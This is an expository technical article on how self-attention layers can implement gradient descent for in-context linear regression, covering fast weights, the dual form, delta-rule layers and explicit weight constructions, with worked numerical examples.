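# How self-attention layers can be built to carry out gradient descent

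## Background: attention, least squares and learning from a prompt

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors and updates each one with information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use it. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. The network can still adapt to a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model continues with "dog".

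One proposed explanation for how a network learns from a prompt is that its layers carry out gradient descent, a standard learning algorithm, on the examples in the prompt. The theoretical support for this comes from constructions, which are explicit settings of a network's weights, each with a proof that the network then computes a particular algorithm. To follow a construction, the reader needs some knowledge of attention and least squares, and a way to write a regression problem as a prompt.

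### Tokens, attention and the rest of the layer

In language models, a token is a piece of text, which the network turns into a vector. In work on constructions, the inputs are already vectors of numbers, and "token" means the vector itself. We write the tokens as e_1, e_2, …. Each layer has a residual connection, which means it computes a change to a token and adds it to the token's previous value, so the token keeps the same number of entries from layer to layer. Gradient descent has the same form, since it adds a correction to the current estimate at each step.

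Attention computes the change. Three weight matrices turn each token into three further vectors. In the column-vector convention of Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, these are

q_j = W_Q e_j (the query vector), k_i = W_K e_i (the key), v_i = W_V e_i (the value).

The dot product k_iᵀ q_j is a score for how relevant token i is to token j, and the value v_i is the content that token i contributes. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

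softmax_i(k_iᵀ q_j) = exp(k_iᵀ q_j) / Σ_m exp(k_mᵀ q_j).

A last matrix P, the projection, maps the weighted sum of values back into the space of tokens. Softmax attention is then the update

e_j ← e_j + P Σ_i softmax_i(k_iᵀ q_j) v_i.

Vaswani and colleagues also divide every score by the square root of the key's dimension, because dot products of high-dimensional vectors tend to be large, and large scores leave the softmax with very small gradients. The matrix W_K can absorb that factor, so the formula omits it.

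Linear self-attention is the same operation without the softmax:

e_j ← e_j + P Σ_i v_i (k_iᵀ q_j).

Suppose the scores of three tokens are 1, 2 and 3. Softmax converts them into weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, while linear attention multiplies the values by 1, 2 and 3 directly. Linear weights can also be negative. If every example appears twice in the prompt, the softmax update does not change but the linear update doubles, so linear constructions usually include a factor of 1/N for a prompt of N examples. Many constructions start with linear attention because its algebra is simple. For a fixed set of keys and values, the update is a linear function of the query vector. However, standard transformers use softmax attention, and results about linear attention do not automatically carry over to it.

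A layer usually runs several attention operations side by side. Each of these "heads" has its own four matrices, and the layer adds up their outputs:

e_j ← e_j + Σ_h P_h Σ_i v_(h,i) (k_(h,i)ᵀ q_(h,j)),

with the softmax around the scores in the standard version. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. One head is enough for a single gradient step.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that acts on each token separately, follows attention. In its original form it adds W_2 max(0, W_1 e_j + b_1) + b_2 to the token, where the maximum applies to each entry. The MLP can compute nonlinear functions of a token's contents, but only attention moves information between tokens. Standard transformers also normalise the entries of each token and add a code for its position in the sequence. Many constructions omit both. Without position codes, the order of the examples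 does not affect attention, which suits regression because the order carries no information.

### A regression problem written as a prompt

The task that runs through this literature is linear regression from a prompt. Somebody picks a hidden weight matrix W⋆, draws N inputs x_1, …, x_N, and computes the labels y_i = W⋆ x_i. The prompt contains the N pairs (x_i, y_i), which are the context examples, and one further input x, the query, whose label the network has to predict. (This query is a different thing from the query vector q_j, which attention computes for every token.)

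Each context token stacks an input on its label, e_i = (x_i, y_i). The query token is (x, 0), with a zero in place of the unknown label. The part of the token that holds y_i is the label slot. The layers update this slot, and the network's answer is the final value in the query's label slot, up to a change of sign. Here the sum in the attention formula runs over the N context tokens only, so the examples affect the query token but are not affected by it. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, enforce this with a mask that removes the query's contribution.

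Putting each input and its label into one token is a convenience. In language, and in several of the regression experiments, they are separate, consecutive tokens. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) proved that one attention layer with position codes can copy each label into the token of its input. A model that receives them separately therefore needs at most one additional layer to produce the stacked format.

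Every prompt comes with new regression weights W⋆, and the network has to extract what it needs to know about them from the examples. The network's own weights (W_Q, W_K, W_V, P and those of the MLP) are the same for all prompts. Training adjusts them to minimize the average squared error of the network's predictions over random prompts. After training, these weights stay fixed and only the tokens change.

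Linear regression is a narrow test-bed and not much like language. Its advantage, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is that statisticians already know the right answers. Exact least squares recovers the hidden weights when there is no noise and enough varied examples. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, is optimal when the noise and the hidden weights are both Gaussian. Gradient descent approaches a solution step by step. Researchers can therefore compare a network with specific algorithms as well as score its performance.

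### Least squares and gradient descent

Least squares looks for the matrix W that minimises the loss

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ_i ‖W x_i − y_i‖².

Its gradient is

∇L(W) = (1/N) Σ_i (W x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ,

and one step of gradient descent with step size η replaces W by W + ΔW, where

ΔW = −η ∇L(W) = (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − W x_i) x_iᵀ.

The bracket y_i − W x_i is the residual of example i: the label minus the current prediction. (It has nothing to do with the residual connection except the name.) Each term of the sum is an outer product, a column vector times a row vector, which gives a matrix. The effect of the step on the prediction for the query x is

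ΔW x = (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − W x_i) (x_iᵀ x).

This is a sum over examples of a vector times a dot product, and so is linear self-attention. The constructions build on that match.

How many steps gradient descent needs depends on the curvature of the loss, which for least squares is the same at every W. The matrix

S = (1/N) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ

describes it. The eigenvalues of S measure how sharply the loss bends in different directions, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number, κ. The step size has to stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, or the iteration can diverge. If η is exactly 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, a single step removes all of the error in the steepest direction. In the flattest direction each step leaves a fraction 1 − 1/κ of the error in place. With κ = 100, that means a reduction of one per cent per step. The number of steps for a given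 accuracy grows roughly in proportion to κ, and since a construction typically spends at least one layer on each step, a badly conditioned prompt calls for a deep network.

In a small example that later sections reuse, the hidden weights are (2, −1), so the label is twice the input's first entry minus its second.

| | Input | Label | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0, 2) |
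| Example 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1, −1) |
| Example 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| Query | (1, 2) | unknown to the network; true answer 0 | (1, 2, 0) |

Gradient descent starts from W = (0, 0), where all predictions are zero, the residuals equal the labels, and the loss is (4 + 1 + 1)/6 = 1. The sum of the residuals times the inputs is 2·(1, 0) − 1·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 0), so the gradient is (−1, 0). A step with η = 1 gives W = (1, 0) and reduces the loss to 1/3.

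The matrix S is one third of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The eigenvalues of S are 1, in the direction (1, 1), and 1/3, in the direction (1, −1), so its condition number is 3. After the first step, the error in the weights is (2, −1) − (1, 0) = (1, −1), which lies entirely in the flat direction, the one with eigenvalue 1/3. Each further step with η = 1 removes a third of the remaining error.

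The prediction for a single query can mislead as a measure of progress, and the residuals on the context examples are a better guide. Here the query's true answer happens to be 0, the same as the placeholder in its label slot, so the starting weights (0, 0) already predict it correctly. After one step the prediction is 1, which is worse, although the weights and the loss have both improved. The prediction then falls back towards 0 as the steps continue.

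### How the question arose

In August 2022 Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on prompts of this kind, with inputs and hidden weights drawn at random in 20 dimensions. It had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples, the point at which exact least squares reaches zero, and 0.0006 after 40. Memorization could not explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors from training would have left an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues concluded that the network encoded some learning algorithm, and left identifying it to further research. By the end of the year three groups had proposed gradient descent as at least part of the answer. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What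 Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, proved that a constant number of standard transformer layers can take a gradient step on one example, and gave a second construction for ridge regression. Von Oswald and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in December 2022, showed that a single layer of linear self-attention can take a step on all the examples at once. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to pretrained language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, though their derivation omits the softmax.

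### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

A construction shows that some weights compute an algorithm, but not that training will find them. Researchers have drawn this distinction from the start. Akyürek and colleagues describe their theorems as bounds on the size of network that suffices to implement an algorithm "(though not necessarily learn)" it. Zhao makes the same point about broader theorems showing that transformers can approximate any continuous learning rule over a bounded set of prompts, calling such a theorem "a possibility result, not a training guarantee".

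Training may not produce the constructed weights. It follows its own gradient through the network's weights, where the loss is not convex, and may stop at a different solution. The training loss also measures only the accuracy of predictions on typical prompts, and different algorithms can give the same predictions. In the running example, exact least squares, Newton's method and a long run of gradient descent all end at (2, −1), so a network that answers every query correctly could be using any of them, or none. To tell algorithms apart, an experimenter has to choose prompts on which their predictions differ, such as those with fewer examples than dimensions, or examine the network's internal computations. When Akyürek and colleagues made such comparisons in 2022, the predictions of a trained 16-layer transformer were closer to those of exact least squares than to those of a single gradient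 step.

For a single layer of linear self-attention and Gaussian inputs, Ahn and colleagues proved in 2023 that a setting of the weights with the lowest possible training loss makes the layer take one gradient step, with the gradient multiplied by a fixed matrix that suits the distribution of inputs. Their results for deeper networks are weaker. They identify settings where the training loss is flat and the network carries out a method of this type, but they don't prove in general that no other weights do better.

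## Linear attention as a weight matrix written by the context

The output of linear attention and the change a gradient step makes to a prediction are both sums of vectors, each multiplied by a dot product. A layer can calculate such a sum in two orders, one of which first combines the context into a weight matrix and then applies that matrix to the query vector. Much of the case for describing attention as learning rests on this rearrangement. The rearrangement is exact, but it holds for any keys and values, so on its own it is weak evidence that a layer learns anything.

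### Regrouping the sum

Leaving out the projection P and the factor 1/N, linear attention returns, for a query vector q,

Σ_i v_i (k_iᵀ q) = Σ_i (v_i k_iᵀ) q = (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q = F q, where F = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ.

On the left, the layer compares the query vector q with every key and adds up the weighted values. On the right, it first combines each value with its key into an outer product, adds these up into a matrix F, and then multiplies F by q. The size of F depends only on the dimensions of the keys and values, not on the length of the prompt.

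In the running example, the keys are the three inputs, the values are their labels, and the query q is the input (1, 2). The dot products of the keys with the query are 1, 2 and 3, so the sum weighted by the values is 2·1 − 1·2 + 1·3 = 3. Multiplying each value by its key and summing first gives F = 2·(1, 0) − 1·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 0), and F q is again 3. Dividing by N = 3 gives 1, which is also the prediction after one gradient step from zero weights.

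The matrix F is an example of fast weights: a temporary weight matrix that exists only during the forward pass and differs from prompt to prompt. The trained matrices W_K, W_V and W_Q are slow weights in this terminology. If the tokens arrive one at a time, the layer can update F as it goes:

F_t = F_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, with output F_t q_t.

Each new token then takes the same amount of computation, however many came before it. Softmax attention does not allow the regrouping, because it applies the exponential to the dot product of key and query before multiplying by the value. It therefore has to keep all earlier keys and values and compare each new query with every key. In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced exp(kᵀq) with φ(k)ᵀφ(q), where φ is a simple function, which separates key and query again and makes the regrouping possible.

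This saving has drawbacks. Irie and Gershman (2025) point out in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that without the softmax, a layer that stores every key and value is no more powerful than one that stores only F. Early linear transformers also performed much worse than transformers with softmax.

### Fast weights before transformers

The idea of weights that change with the input is older than attention. In 1981 von der Malsburg proposed multiplying a network's lasting weights by quickly changing "fast weights", and in 1987 Hinton and Plaut added the two together and trained them at different learning rates. According to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), no network before 1991 learned by gradient descent how to compute the changes to fast weights.

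Schmidhuber took that step in a series of papers from 1991 to 1993. In his design, a slow network reads the input and produces changes to the weights of a fast network. Training adjusts only the slow network. A full weight matrix usually has too many entries for a network to output directly, so the slow network outputs two vectors whose outer product is the weight change. Associative memories of the 1960s and 1970s also stored patterns as outer products, but their designers chose the patterns in advance, whereas the slow network learns which ones to store. The 1993 paper describes the mechanism in terms of "internal spotlights of attention".

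Schlag and colleagues showed in 2021 that linear self-attention is essentially the same system. The matrices W_K and W_V belong to the slow network, and F is the fast one. Ba and colleagues had already connected a recurrent variant of fast weights to attention in 2016, and Katharopoulos and colleagues had derived the token-by-token form. The systems differ in that the version from the early 1990s applied F to the input itself, without a separate query projection, and many linear transformers divide the output by a normalising term.

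### The dual form of a trained layer

Sums of outer products also arise in ordinary training. Consider a linear layer y = W x somewhere in a network. At training step t it receives an input x_t, and backpropagation supplies g_t, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is g_t x_tᵀ. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore adds δ_t x_tᵀ to the weights, where δ_t = −η g_t is the error signal. After T steps from the initial weights W_0,

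W = W_0 + Σ_t δ_t x_tᵀ,

and the output for a new input x is

W x = W_0 x + Σ_t δ_t (x_tᵀ x).

So the trained layer's output equals its initial output plus linear attention over its training history. The past inputs are the keys, the error signals are the values, and the new input is the query. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber call this the dual form in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). They credit it to Aizerman and colleagues, who derived it in 1964 for the perceptron, an early single-layer neural network.

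The identity holds for any differentiable loss, since each supplies an error signal δ_t. With squared error, δ_t is η times the residual. The identity also holds for a layer deep inside a network, where x_t is the output of the layers below it. Every past example stays in the sum, with the error signal it had when the model was trained on it. An input orthogonal to all past inputs gets the output W_0 x, as if there had been no training. Irie and colleagues used the dual form in 2022 to examine which training examples small image classifiers and language models draw on for a given prediction. They note that the decomposition is not unique, because many sets of keys and values add up to the same matrix.

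This training history differs from a single attention layer in that the error signal δ_t depends on the weights at step t, and therefore on all earlier examples, while the layer's value v_i = W_V e_i depends only on token i. A single batch step is a closer counterpart to the layer because it computes all the error signals at the same starting weights.

### The identity in reverse

Dai and colleagues applied the dual form backwards. They began with an attention layer in a language model, removed the softmax as an approximation, and divided the tokens that the layer attends to into two groups: those of the demonstrations (the worked examples in the prompt) and those of the query text itself. Regrouping each part gives

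output = (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL) q.

Here W_ZSL (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning) is the sum of outer products over the query's own tokens, the matrix the layer would apply with no demonstrations. ΔW_ICL is the same kind of sum over the demonstration tokens. The demonstrations therefore in effect add ΔW_ICL to W_ZSL. Dai and colleagues call the values of the demonstration tokens "meta-gradients" and conclude that in-context learning is a form of implicit finetuning.

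The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it does not establish the conclusion by itself. The error signals in the dual form come from a loss, whereas the reversed version has none. Its values are W_V times the tokens, and they count as gradients only because they take the gradients' place in the formula. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (Ren and Liu, 2023) calls the comparison "more of a formal resemblance" because it specifies neither the loss function nor the training data.

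Dai and colleagues support their reading by comparing in-context learning with finetuning that changes only W_K and W_V. Both add a change to W_ZSL, but any matrix equals W_ZSL plus some change, and these two changes have different structures. In the first layer, ΔW_ICL depends only on the demonstrations and is the same for every query text. The finetuned matrix is (W_V + ΔW_V) X Xᵀ (W_K + ΔW_K)ᵀ, where the columns of X are the query's own tokens, so every term of the change involves those tokens. The theory alone does not show that in-context learning and this finetuning are alike. Dai and colleagues' experimental comparison of prompting and finetuning in language models is separate evidence.

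### Overlapping keys and the delta rule

With the additive write F + v kᵀ, retrieval mixes the stored values if their keys overlap. If all keys have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, F k_j returns exactly v_j, because every other term contains a dot product of zero. But a space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal vectors, so a layer that stores more than d pairs will make retrieval errors, as Schlag and colleagues observe.

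Suppose a layer stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The additive rule writes F = 5·(1, 0) + 10·(0.6, 0.8) = (11, 8). The first key then retrieves 11 instead of 5, and the second retrieves 13 instead of 10.

Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive write with the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960. The layer first looks up what the memory currently holds under the new key, and then writes only the difference:

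F_t = F_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − F_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ.

The network computes the write strength β_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the token. With β = 1, the first pair gives F = (5, 0), which already returns 3 for the key (0.6, 0.8). The layer therefore writes 10 − 3 = 7 under that key, which gives F = (5, 0) + 7·(0.6, 0.8) = (9.2, 5.6).

| Key | Stored value | Retrieved after additive writes | Retrieved after delta-rule writes |
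|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 11 | 9.2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | 13 | 10 |

The newest value is now correct, but the older one is still badly off, because a correction along (0.6, 0.8) also changes what (1, 0) retrieves. If the layer could go through both pairs repeatedly, the error on the first key would fall to 36 per cent of its previous size with each pass, and F would approach (5, 8.75), which returns both values correctly. A sequence layer normally sees each token once, though some newer layers solve the regression exactly instead. The delta rule works best when a value changes. If the key (1, 0) holds 5 and the layer then writes 10 under the same key, the memory returns 10, whereas the additive rule would return 15.

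The bracket in the delta rule is a residual, and the update is one gradient step from F_(t−1) on the squared error ½‖v_t − F k_t‖². The additive write is also a gradient step, but on the loss −v_tᵀ F k_t, which decreases as the dot product between the retrieved and desired values grows. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (2025) derives both updates this way. Irie and Gershman extend the list to many other layers, including those that let old content fade. In the selection below, λ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that controls the fading, and ‖F‖² is the sum of the squared entries of F.

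| Layer | Update of F | Loss for one gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | F + v kᵀ | −vᵀ F k |
| Mamba-2 | λ F + v kᵀ | −vᵀ F k + ((1 − λ)/2) ‖F‖² |
| DeltaNet | F + β (v − F k) kᵀ | ½ ‖v − F k‖² |
| Gated DeltaNet | λ F + β (v − λ F k) kᵀ | (1/2λ) ‖v − λ F k‖² + ((1 − λ)/2β) ‖F‖² |

Schlag and colleagues proposed the DeltaNet layer, and Gated DeltaNet adds fading to it. As *Depth Memory* (2026) explains, DeltaProduct takes several gradient steps per token instead of one, and Preconditioned DeltaNet adjusts the step to the curvature of the loss. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing old content from writing new content. Its model averaged 53.1 on language modelling and common-sense tests, against 52.1 for Gated DeltaNet.

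Large language models now also use the delta rule. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which extends Gated DeltaNet with finer control over forgetting. Its 48-billion-parameter model, which also contains some full attention layers, outperformed a version that used full attention throughout and was trained with the same recipe. In July 2026 the developer, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that, according to Kimi, also builds on Kimi Delta Attention. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full attention layer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that removing Qwen3.5's delta-rule layers multiplies its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 35,000, while removing its full attention layers multiplies it by about 82. This somewhat overstates the difference, since three times as many layers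 are removed in the first case.

The designers of these models built in the gradient step, so nobody has to infer it from the algebra. But training still determines the keys and values, which define the regression problem that the layer works on. That problem may have little to do with the task in the prompt.

### Folding the context into the MLP

Attention does not have to be linear for the context to act like a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove an exact result for a whole transformer block, in which an MLP follows the attention layer. Let a be the attention output for a query token when the context is absent, and a_C the output when it is present. The first thing the MLP does is multiply this vector by its weight matrix W_1. To get the same result without the context, W_1 has to change by some ΔW such that

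(W_1 + ΔW) a = W_1 a_C.

One solution is

ΔW = W_1 (a_C − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying ΔW by a confirms this, since aᵀa cancels ‖a‖² and leaves W_1 (a_C − a), the missing part. ΔW is a single outer product, so it has rank one. It has the smallest sum of squared entries of all the matrices that satisfy the equation, and it does not change the output for any vector orthogonal to a.

The formula requires a to be nonzero, and it is sufficient only if the attention output reaches the rest of the network through W_1 alone. In a standard transformer, a residual connection also carries the attention output past the MLP, so Dherin and colleagues add a_C − a to the MLP's final bias. With both the weight and bias changes made in every layer, the result extends to a stack of blocks. They confirmed this numerically on a 10-layer transformer, where the outputs with the context matched those with the changed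 weights to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) generalises the result to any token position and any block.

Many current language models have no biases to change. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) instead adjust the scale factors of the normalisation that blocks like Gemma's apply to the MLP's output. This requires every entry of the MLP's output to be nonzero. A more general theorem in the same paper covers Llama and several other designs. In tests on Gemma 3, the modified model without the prompt reproduced the output of the original model with it almost perfectly, but the procedure had to recompute the changes for every generated token.

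The main limit of this result is that ΔW must be recomputed for each query, whereas ordinary learning produces one set of weights for all later inputs. ΔW depends on a and a_C, which vary with the query token. For linear attention, if F is the matrix written by the context, then a_C − a = F q, and the change becomes W_1 F (q aᵀ/‖a‖²). F is the same for all queries, but the factor in brackets is not. Dherin and colleagues also fitted a single fixed change to up to 100 queries at once, for a one-layer model trained on linear regression. Fitting to more queries made the change work better on new ones, but it remained an approximation.

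The proof applies not just to attention but to any layer that produces one vector with the context and another without it, including a recurrent network, and the weights can be random. For any two nonzero vectors, some matrix maps one to the other, and Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output. The theorem therefore shows that a context can act as a weight change, but not that the change amounts to learning.

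Dherin and colleagues then add the context tokens one at a time and write the resulting sequence of weight changes as gradient descent, with a different loss at each step. They acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way. Their evidence that the changes are related to the task comes from experiments on a transformer trained on linear regression. The implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the gradients from finetuning on the same examples, and both reduced the test error in similar ways.

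### Why the identity is too permissive

The same freedom affects the written matrix F. Take any keys and any values, and define the loss

L(F) = −Σ_i v_iᵀ F k_i.

The gradient of this loss is −Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ, so one gradient step of size 1 from F = 0 produces the matrix that linear attention applies. This holds even for random weights and random tokens. Ren and Liu prove a corresponding theorem for softmax attention, where the inputs of the implicit training set are W_K x_i and the labels are W_V x_i. This supplies the loss and the data that were missing from Dai and colleagues' account, but it derives both from the layer's own weights, so every attention layer counts as performing gradient descent in this sense.

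The linear loss is also an odd thing to minimise. Unless the written matrix is zero, the loss has no minimum, since scaling F up keeps reducing it. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so a second step would write the same matrix again. The squared error ½ Σ_i ‖v_i − F k_i‖² has the same first step from F = 0, Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ, because the residuals there are the values themselves. We therefore can't tell from the written matrix which loss is the right one. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time regression*, interpret linear attention as one batch step on least squares.

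An experiment in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even the direction of the gradient can be irrelevant. The paper studies layers whose fast weights form a small network. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step meant to train this network to map the key to the value. Liu and colleagues reversed the gradient's sign, so that every step made the fit worse, and retrained the models from scratch. A language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3 to 79.6 per cent. If the layers worked by memorising which value belongs to which key, the reversal should have made the models worse.

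Their explanation is that the layers are a form of linear attention, and that training can absorb the reversed sign into the value projection W_V. In the language model, the inner loss was a dot product, like the linear loss above, so a flipped W_V restores the original write. The delta rule is less flexible. A gradient step in the wrong direction on the squared error gives

F + β F k kᵀ − β v kᵀ.

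Flipping the sign of v corrects the last term, but the middle term then amplifies the old value when it should erase it. Liu and colleagues also found that extra gradient steps at test time improved the fit but made the models perform worse. This is weaker evidence because the rest of each network had been trained with the original number of steps.

To claim that a layer learns a task by gradient descent, a researcher therefore has to specify the loss and the data without reference to the layer's weights. In the regression problem, the task supplies the inputs and labels, and the researcher chooses the squared error in advance. The claim can then turn out to be false, as it does in the running example if W_V picks out the first entry of each input instead of the label. The values are then 1, 0 and 1, the written matrix is 1·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 1) = (2, 1), and the prediction for the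 query, after division by 3, is 4/3. This layer also takes a gradient step on its own linear loss, but its prediction would be 4/3 whatever the labels were.

The two losses also give different updates at the second step. After one step with η = 1 on the least-squares problem, the weights are (1, 0) and the residuals of the three examples are 1, −1 and 0. The second step on the squared error writes these residuals, while a second step on the linear loss would write the labels 2, −1 and 1 again.

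## Weights that make one layer take one gradient step

To take a gradient step on the task in the prompt, an attention layer has to compare inputs with each other and use its prediction errors on the examples as the values. Von Oswald and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives weights that do this exactly for single-head linear self-attention. The proof is a short matrix multiplication, but it relies on some demanding assumptions: each input shares a token with its label, the query token already contains the starting weights' prediction, and the loss is the squared error.

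### The four matrices

Let W_0 be the weights from which gradient descent starts. The context tokens are (x_i, y_i), as before. The query token is (x, −W_0 x), which for W_0 = 0 is the familiar (x, 0). Since each token has an input part and a label slot, each weight matrix has four blocks. With a semicolon between the upper and lower blocks, the matrices are

W_K = W_Q = [I, 0; 0, 0],

W_V = [0, 0; W_0, −I],

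P = (η/N) I,

where I is an identity matrix of the right size.

The key and query matrices keep each token's input and set its label to zero. The key of example i is therefore (x_i, 0), the query of token j is (x_j, 0), and their dot product is x_iᵀ x_j. If the matrices kept the labels, the scores between examples would also contain products of labels, which do not occur in the gradient.

The value matrix computes v_i = (0, W_0 x_i − y_i), where the second entry is the starting weights' prediction minus the label, or the negative of the residual. The upper blocks of the matrix are zero, so the layer changes only the label slots, not the inputs. The projection P multiplies by the step size and divides by the number of examples.

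Multiplying everything out gives the change to token j:

P Σ_i v_i (k_iᵀ q_j) = (η/N) Σ_i (0, W_0 x_i − y_i) (x_iᵀ x_j) = (0, −ΔW x_j),

where ΔW = (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − W_0 x_i) x_iᵀ is the weight change from one gradient step. A context token therefore becomes (x_j, y_j − ΔW x_j). The query token becomes (x, −(W_0 + ΔW) x), and multiplying its label slot by −1 gives the prediction after the step. Since all the errors refer to W_0, this is one step on the whole batch.

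No token ever holds the weights W_0 + ΔW. The layer changes the labels instead, which has the same effect on the loss:

L(W_0 + ΔW) = (1/2N) Σ_i ‖W_0 x_i − (y_i − ΔW x_i)‖².

On the right-hand side, the weights are still W_0, and ΔW's prediction has been subtracted from each label. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) calls this view of transformed targets "unnatural" to work with. The view is useful because a further layer needs the changed labels to take the next gradient step.

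In the running example, with W_0 = 0 and η = 1, the value matrix reverses the sign of each label, so the label-slot entries of the three values are −2, 1 and −1. For every token, including the query, the layer multiplies these entries by that token's scores, adds the products and divides by 3.

| Token | Input | Scores with examples 1, 2, 3 | Label slot before | Change | Label slot after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
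| Example 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Example 2 | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Example 3 | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Query | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Reversing the sign of the query's slot gives the prediction 1, as in the earlier calculation. The context slots now hold 1, −1 and 0, which are the residuals for the weights (1, 0). These implied weights can be read from the layer's predictions for the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1 and 0.

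Because P contains a fixed N, the weights suit only one prompt length. If every example were repeated, this layer would take a step with η = 2, the limit of stability for this problem. Definitions of linear attention that divide by the number of examples in the prompt avoid this dependence on prompt length.

### The minus sign, the query token and the free choices

A layer that only has to predict the query's label doesn't need the minus sign. With P = −(η/N) I and W_0 x in the query's label slot, the slot would hold the prediction after the update. But the same matrices act on every token, so the context labels would become y_i + ΔW x_i, which moves them in the wrong direction. This is harmless with a single layer, because the context tokens aren't used again. Later layers in a deeper network do use them, so the construction subtracts the update in every label slot and reverses the sign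 of the query's slot once at the end.

The sum over i leaves out the query token. If the layer included it, the query would act as an additional example whose label is whatever its slot contains. For W_0 = 0, this makes no difference in the first layer, because the slot holds zero and the additional value is therefore zero. In later layers the slot holds minus the current prediction, which is the residual of an example with input x and label 0, so including the query would move its prediction towards zero. This would help in the running example, but only because the true answer there is 0. For other starting weights, the problem arises in the first layer. The query's value would be 2W_0 x and its score with itself xᵀx, so the prediction would no longer be a linear function of x. Von Oswald and colleagues' trained layers did not need the exclusion, because training began from small attention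 weights, which correspond to W_0 close to zero.

Other choices of the four matrices also work. The score of tokens i and j is e_iᵀ (W_Kᵀ W_Q) e_j, and the projected value is (P W_V) e_i, so the output depends only on the products W_Kᵀ W_Q and P W_V. Doubling W_K and halving W_Q leaves the output unchanged, as does multiplying one product by a number and dividing the other by it. If W_0 = 0 and only the query's answer matters, the blocks of W_Kᵀ W_Q that multiply the query's label slot have no effect because the slot is zero, and the rows of P W_V that write to the input part don't affect the answer. Comparing a trained layer with the construction therefore requires comparing the products, after correcting for scale.

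Softmax attention can use the same assignment of keys, queries and values. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that if keys and queries are computed from the input and values from the label, the output of a softmax head on a long context points in the same direction as the prediction after one gradient step from zero, though its length can differ.

### When inputs and labels arrive separately

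The gradient contains the products y_i x_iᵀ, and linear attention forms them because the value and the key of example i come from the same token. If x_i and y_i are in separate tokens, no token can supply both, so a single layer cannot take the step. The copying layer mentioned earlier, from von Oswald and colleagues' Proposition 3, first puts x_i and y_i in the same token.

Each token now consists of some content c_j, which is either an input or a label, and a position code p_j, a list of zeros with a single 1 in place j. The running example becomes a sequence of seven tokens with the contents (1, 0), 2, (0, 1), −1, (1, 1), 1 and (1, 2), padded to equal length. The weights of the copying layer produce the following vectors:

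- The query vector of token j is p_(j+1), the position code of the next token.
- The key of token i is its own position code, p_i.
- The value of token i is (0, c_i − p_(i−1)), its content minus the position code of the token before it.

The dot product of query vector and key is 1 for the next token and 0 for all others. Token j therefore receives exactly one value and becomes

(c_j, p_j) + (0, c_(j+1) − p_j) = (c_j, c_(j+1)).

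The new content replaces the position code. In the example, the first token becomes (1, 0) with the label 2, as Proposition 1 requires.

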